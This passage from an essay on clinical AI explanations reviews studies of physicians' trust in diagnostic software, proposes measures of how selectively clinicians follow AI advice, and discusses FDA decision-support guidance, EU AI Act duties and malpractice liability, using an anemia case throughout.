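Experience may not correct doctors' misplaced trust in AI. In *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, although both groups responded equally. Physicians decided whom to treat and could learn from the results, but they generally went on trusting the classification. In a second experiment, the treatment did nothing for anyone, and the physicians failed to realize this. Doctors usually get less feedback in ordinary practice. If the software wrongly labels the patient with rheumatoid arthritis "not iron deficient" and nobody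 tests further, her doctor may never find out.

### Asking physicians to judge the advice

If clinicians' trust does not adjust by itself, software could ask them to consider whether the AI's advice is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* with 20 physicians from one Japanese university hospital department, who had qualified six or seven years earlier on average. Each physician read 20 cases based on real patients. Each case included a medical history taken by an AI system and the system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The physicians had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of them also had to say whether they thought the AI's list included the correct diagnosis, which it did in exactly half of the cases.

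The physicians who answered this extra question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others (P = 0.27). The interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 13, so the question is unlikely to have helped much in this form.

The physicians' answers show why:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician said it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
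| Physician said it was missing | 13 | 36 |

When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, they noticed only 36 times out of 100. They said the list contained the right diagnosis in 151 of the 200 cases. Their judgments were right 61.5% of the time, whereas answering "yes" to every case would have been right 50% of the time.

Physicians who judged the list correctly also diagnosed the patient correctly more often (54.5% against 20.8%). Knowing the diagnosis may explain both results, because a doctor who recognizes appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the list helps with the diagnosis. Being asked to judge the list may even have made physicians trust it more. At the end, those who had judged it put the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the others put it at 45%, which was closer to the truth, but this difference may be due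 to chance (P = 0.12).

The question gave the physicians no new information, and a doctor who has missed a diagnosis has little reason to suspect that a plausible list of ten diagnoses omits it too. Sakamoto and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier drone simulation, in which software warned people who were trusting it too much as its accuracy fell.

### Showing how the software did on similar patients

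Software can supply that information by reporting how often it has been right for similar patients. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 272 participants to test five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which they say is the most common approach, did not improve decisions. Decisions improved when participants saw how it had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants did not report understanding the system any better.

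The abstract calls these people participants, not physicians, so it is unclear how far the result applies to clinicians, who have their own view of which cases are difficult. The idea still suits clinical software because reliability varies between kinds of patients. Suppose an iron-deficiency classifier is right for 90% of patients overall and returns "not iron deficient, 0.85" for the patient with rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 50. The software finds 40 past patients with inflammatory disease, a ferritin between 30 and 100 and a confirmed diagnosis. Its label was right for 24 of them, or 60%. A doctor who sees only the 90% might accept the label, but one who sees the 60% has good reason to order another test, even if she has forgotten that inflammation raises ferritin.

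This shows a doctor how often the software was right about similar earlier patients, whereas explanations that use similar images show what those patients had. It gives no reasons for the label, so it fits the view of those who would rely on tested accuracy, but it measures accuracy in a much narrower group of patients than a validation study usually does.

The method is imprecise when there are few similar patients. A 60% success rate among 40 patients has a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%, and an unusual patient may have only five or ten similar cases. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. If the software matched patients on ferritin and age but ignored inflammation, it would mix patients for whom the label is usually right with patients for whom it is often wrong, and the combined figure would make the label look too reliable for the second group. The past patients also need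 diagnoses made independently of the software, which are hardest to get for patients who had no further tests.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure to it rather than through explanation. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues saw outcomes but learned little from them, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves that the outcomes contradicted the classification, whereas users who get a summary of past results don't have to do the counting. If so, a hospital should not expect doctors to discover a system's weak points just by using it.

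### Measuring whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

A study would need to show that an explanation makes clinicians more selective. A simple measure is

selectivity = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

A clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 0, as does one who rejects all of it. An explanation that only made clinicians more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct, would change the score little.

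A rough calculation from Chanda and colleagues' figures assumes that a fifth of the diagnoses shown to clinicians were wrong, which is about what a balanced accuracy of 81% suggests. The agreement rates then imply that clinicians agreed with right diagnoses about 80.6% of the time without the explanation and 82.4% with it. Subtracting their agreement with wrong diagnoses gives a selectivity of 17.6 points without the explanation and 14.5 with it. Chance could easily produce a drop of this size, but there is no sign here that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

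Agreement is an imperfect measure, because a clinician may reach the same wrong diagnosis by herself. Researchers can separate the two by recording her diagnosis before she sees the advice and then counting two kinds of change:

harmful changes = switches from a right diagnosis to wrong advice / cases where she started right and the advice was wrong

helpful changes = switches from a wrong diagnosis to right advice / cases where she started wrong and the advice was right

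An explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice if it makes them less likely to switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, without making them much less likely to switch from a wrong one to a right one. To test this, an experiment should show one group of clinicians the AI's label and another group the same label with its explanation. Both groups should record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, because doing so may itself change how they treat the advice. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the researchers should also record what clinicians do after rejecting the advice, since a doctor who rejects "not iron deficient" and orders a useful test has done better than one who rejects it and guesses.

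The study also needs many more wrong labels than most experiments have included. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful changes from 40% to 30% would require about 350 eligible decisions in each group. At four decisions per clinician, that is nearly 90 clinicians in each group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The wrong labels should be real mistakes by the software, shown with the explanations it produced for them. Errors invented by researchers may be easier to notice than those caused by misleading patterns in the data.

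Asking clinicians to rate their trust in the advice on every case would show whether they trust the software more when it is right. Researchers could then calculate the chance that a clinician rates a randomly chosen correct label higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the AUROC calculation with trust ratings in place of a model's probabilities, so a score of 0.5 would mean that the clinician's ratings don't distinguish right advice from wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, recorded the necessary data for each of 21 cases: a trust rating, a decision to accept or reject the advice, and whether the advice was correct. The same design could test the effect of explanations if half of the participants saw the recommendations without them.

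## Do clinicians need reasons to answer for a decision?

Explanations have not reliably made clinicians more accurate or better at deciding when to trust software. Some people would still require them, because a clinician has to justify a diagnosis to the patient, to colleagues and sometimes to a court. On this view, a doctor owes a patient reasons even if the doctor's decisions are usually right, just as a judge owes them to a defendant.

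### What a doctor owes the patient

Doctors often look for a source of bleeding after diagnosing iron deficiency, so the woman with anemia may face a colonoscopy. If she asks why, a doctor who has only the label can answer that the software gave iron deficiency a probability of 0.94, which gives her little to respond to. If the doctor answers that her iron stores are nearly empty and that bleeding is a common cause, she can mention that she gives blood every few months, which might change the plan. Colleagues need reasons too. If her hemoglobin has not risen after three months of iron tablets, the next doctor has to work out whether the diagnosis was wrong, and a label doesn't show which findings to recheck.

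*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, similarly argues that people can't challenge a mistaken or unfair automated decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Neither document is about medicine, where a doctor usually mediates between the software and the patient and can give her own reasons.

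The main objection is that doctors already justify diagnoses with tests they can't explain. Few could describe how a ferritin test works, but nobody thinks this makes their diagnoses unjustified. If a patient asks, the doctor can say that the test has agreed well with bone marrow examinations. She could likewise defend a classifier by saying how often it was right in similar patients. This argument applies London's point about aspirin and lithium to accountability.

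The comparison is only partly convincing. A doctor combines a ferritin result with other findings and can doubt it if it doesn't fit them. A diagnostic label is the conclusion, so a doctor who relies on it alone can say how accurate the software is but not what about this patient supports the diagnosis.

Still, the doctor can often supply that part herself, for example by looking up the ferritin of 8. The duty to give reasons therefore strongly supports explanations only when the doctor could not work out the reasons alone. In some of those cases, nobody can give a familiar medical reason, and an honest doctor would cite the software's record in testing. One example is the model that detects atrial fibrillation from a normal-looking electrocardiogram.

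A post-hoc explanation can make a doctor's account less truthful. If the explanation cites ferritin when the classifier relied on a prescription for iron tablets, a doctor who repeats it tells the patient something false. The doctor's account would be easier to defend if she gave the ferritin as her own reason.

### The American rule

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the reasons helps to determine how the government regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including much diagnostic software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from that oversight, but only if its intended use meets four conditions:

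1. The software does not analyze a medical image, or a signal such as an electrocardiogram tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

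Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the Act, letting clinicians check the basis of the advice can therefore partly replace FDA oversight.

Software that reads images fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how good its heat maps or other explanations are. The exemption matters mostly for software that works from health records, such as the anemia systems.

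### One answer or a list of options

The Act does not define a "recommendation", and the FDA has changed its reading of the word. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but developers use it to predict whether the agency will treat their product as a device.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA considered software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment to replace the clinician's judgment rather than support it. It also counted a probability for one particular disease as a specific answer, but accepted a list of options, ranked or not. Its reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it thought more likely when software gives one answer. The FDA also excluded software for urgent decisions, since a clinician in a hurry has little time to consider anything else.

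Critics said these conditions had no basis in the statute. They included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Frier Levitt, another law firm, describes a common complaint that developers had to build artificial choices into tools even where guidelines pointed to one best option. The FDA defended its position in January 2025, when it rejected a formal petition against the guidance, but loosened that position a year later, according to an article in the National Law Review.

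The FDA issued new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 and a corrected version on January 29. Under this guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis still fails the condition about recommendations. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such software legally remains a device, so the agency could start enforcing those rules without a new law.

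In one FDA example close to the anemia case, software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a professional reviews and finalizes it. Another example is a tool that predicts the long-term risk of heart disease, although a tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would remain under oversight. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves developers to guess how improbable the alternatives must be.

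The best available comparison does not support the FDA's 2022 preference for lists, though the preference has some intuitive appeal. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis much more often when it headed a list of five than when it stood alone. This single experiment used an older language model and can't settle the matter, but a list doesn't guarantee that clinicians will consider the alternatives.

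### What counts as a reviewable basis

The condition about independent review has changed less. In both versions, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should cover the general method, the data, and the results of validation studies, including groups for whom performance is poor or untested. The output should also include patient-specific information, such as missing or unexpected values. The 2026 version adds that developers should avoid overloading clinicians with information.

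Much of this list is evidence of how accurate the software was in testing. A clinician who reviews the basis for a recommendation, in the FDA's sense, therefore considers both the reasons for it and how well the software performed on other patients.

Good validation is not enough, though. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and reported how it performed, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It still fails, partly because it does not show which inputs it used or which variables mattered most to the recommendation. The developer also withheld details that would help clinicians judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

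Software for urgent decisions also fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The 2026 guidance removed urgency from the condition about recommendations but kept it in this one. Software that chooses tests for chest pain in the emergency department would probably remain a device even if it showed every step.

This condition has two weaknesses. First, it covers what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test "in some cases" whether clinicians can do it. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, suggests that access to an explanation often doesn't prevent reliance on bad advice. Second, the FDA does not recommend testing whether an explanation is faithful, so a rationale that a language model wrote for another model's label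 could be accepted as the basis for that label.

### The woman with anemia

The woman's hemoglobin, MCV and ferritin are single laboratory results, which the FDA counts as medical information, so software that analyzes them meets the first two conditions. The 2026 guidance has no example about anemia, so the table below is an interpretation. It assumes that the developer also documents the data and the validation studies.

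| Output | Can the clinician review the basis? | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Iron-deficiency anemia, 0.94" | Probably not | Device | Device |
| The same label with a score for each finding | Probably | Device | Probably no enforcement |
| Pathway ending in one diagnosis | Yes | Device | Probably no enforcement |
| Pathway so far, with a ranked list of next tests | Yes | Exempt | Exempt |

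The bare label resembles the mammogram software, because the clinician can't see what influenced it. Feature scores show that ferritin counted most, but they are a weaker basis for a decision than a pathway because they don't show how the classifier interpreted a ferritin of 8. The FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline. A pathway that follows the written anemia guideline does this. A pathway learned from hospital records is harder to review, because it doesn't show why one test came before another.

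The single diagnosis would probably qualify for the FDA's new leniency because the woman's probability of iron deficiency is at least 90%, though the agency might not consider a 10% chance of something else "highly improbable". It would not qualify before the ferritin result, when her MCV raises the probability only to about 60%. The patient with rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 50 would not qualify either, because her probability of iron deficiency is close to 50%. The rule works well in her case, because software that had to list both diagnoses would alert the doctor to possible iron deficiency, which the single label "not iron deficient" leaves out.

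The rule also affects how a pathway system should word its advice. Under the 2022 version, the instruction "order ferritin" was a specific directive and would have made the software a device, while a ranked list of tests with ferritin at the top would not have. The 2026 version might allow the single instruction if ferritin is the only appropriate next test.

### European duties and their new dates

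The European Union's AI Act also combines accuracy with explanation, but for software that is already regulated. The law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, explains that the Act treats a medical device as high-risk AI if an outside body must assess it before sale. Most diagnostic AI needs such an assessment.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce it, but they have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A classifier that returns only a label might therefore comply if its instructions are thorough, although regulators and courts could read the transparency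 requirement more strictly.

The next article, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not prescribe any. A hospital could meet part of this duty with the kind of information Gurney and colleagues tested, which shows how often the software was right for similar patients.

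The "right to explanation" gives patients less than its name suggests. Under *Article 86*, also published by the European Commission, people can ask whoever used the AI to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because of the separate rules for regulated products in Annex I, so the woman with anemia would normally have no claim under this article and would have to rely on national rules about what doctors must tell patients. AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, also expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains a similar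 one.

The main duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I, such as most diagnostic software | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

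The postponement covers the duties on transparency and human oversight but, according to the amended *Article 113*, not the right to an explanation, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. That right may have little effect until December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.

A system already on the market in August 2028 has to comply with the new duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's duties there, including those on transparency and oversight. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, had sought a single set of rules for medical technology but did not get it (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

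### If the patient sues

In American malpractice law, the main question is whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows the software's advice to give an unusual treatment risks liability if it harms the patient, even if the software is more accurate on average. She is largely protected if she gives standard care instead, even when the software was right to recommend something unusual.

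Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors may judge doctors somewhat differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they showed no similar leniency for rejecting it.

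In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a case in which a patient was suing a radiologist over a missed abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the software was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist in some versions of the case. This is modest evidence that a doctor can defend a decision with figures about the software's accuracy. Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so these experiments are only a rough guide to verdicts.

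Neither experiment varied whether the software explained its advice, so they do not show whether reasons protect a doctor. A pathway in the patient's record could help a doctor who followed it show which findings supported her diagnosis, but it could also help a patient's lawyer show that a doctor never ordered a recommended ferritin test.
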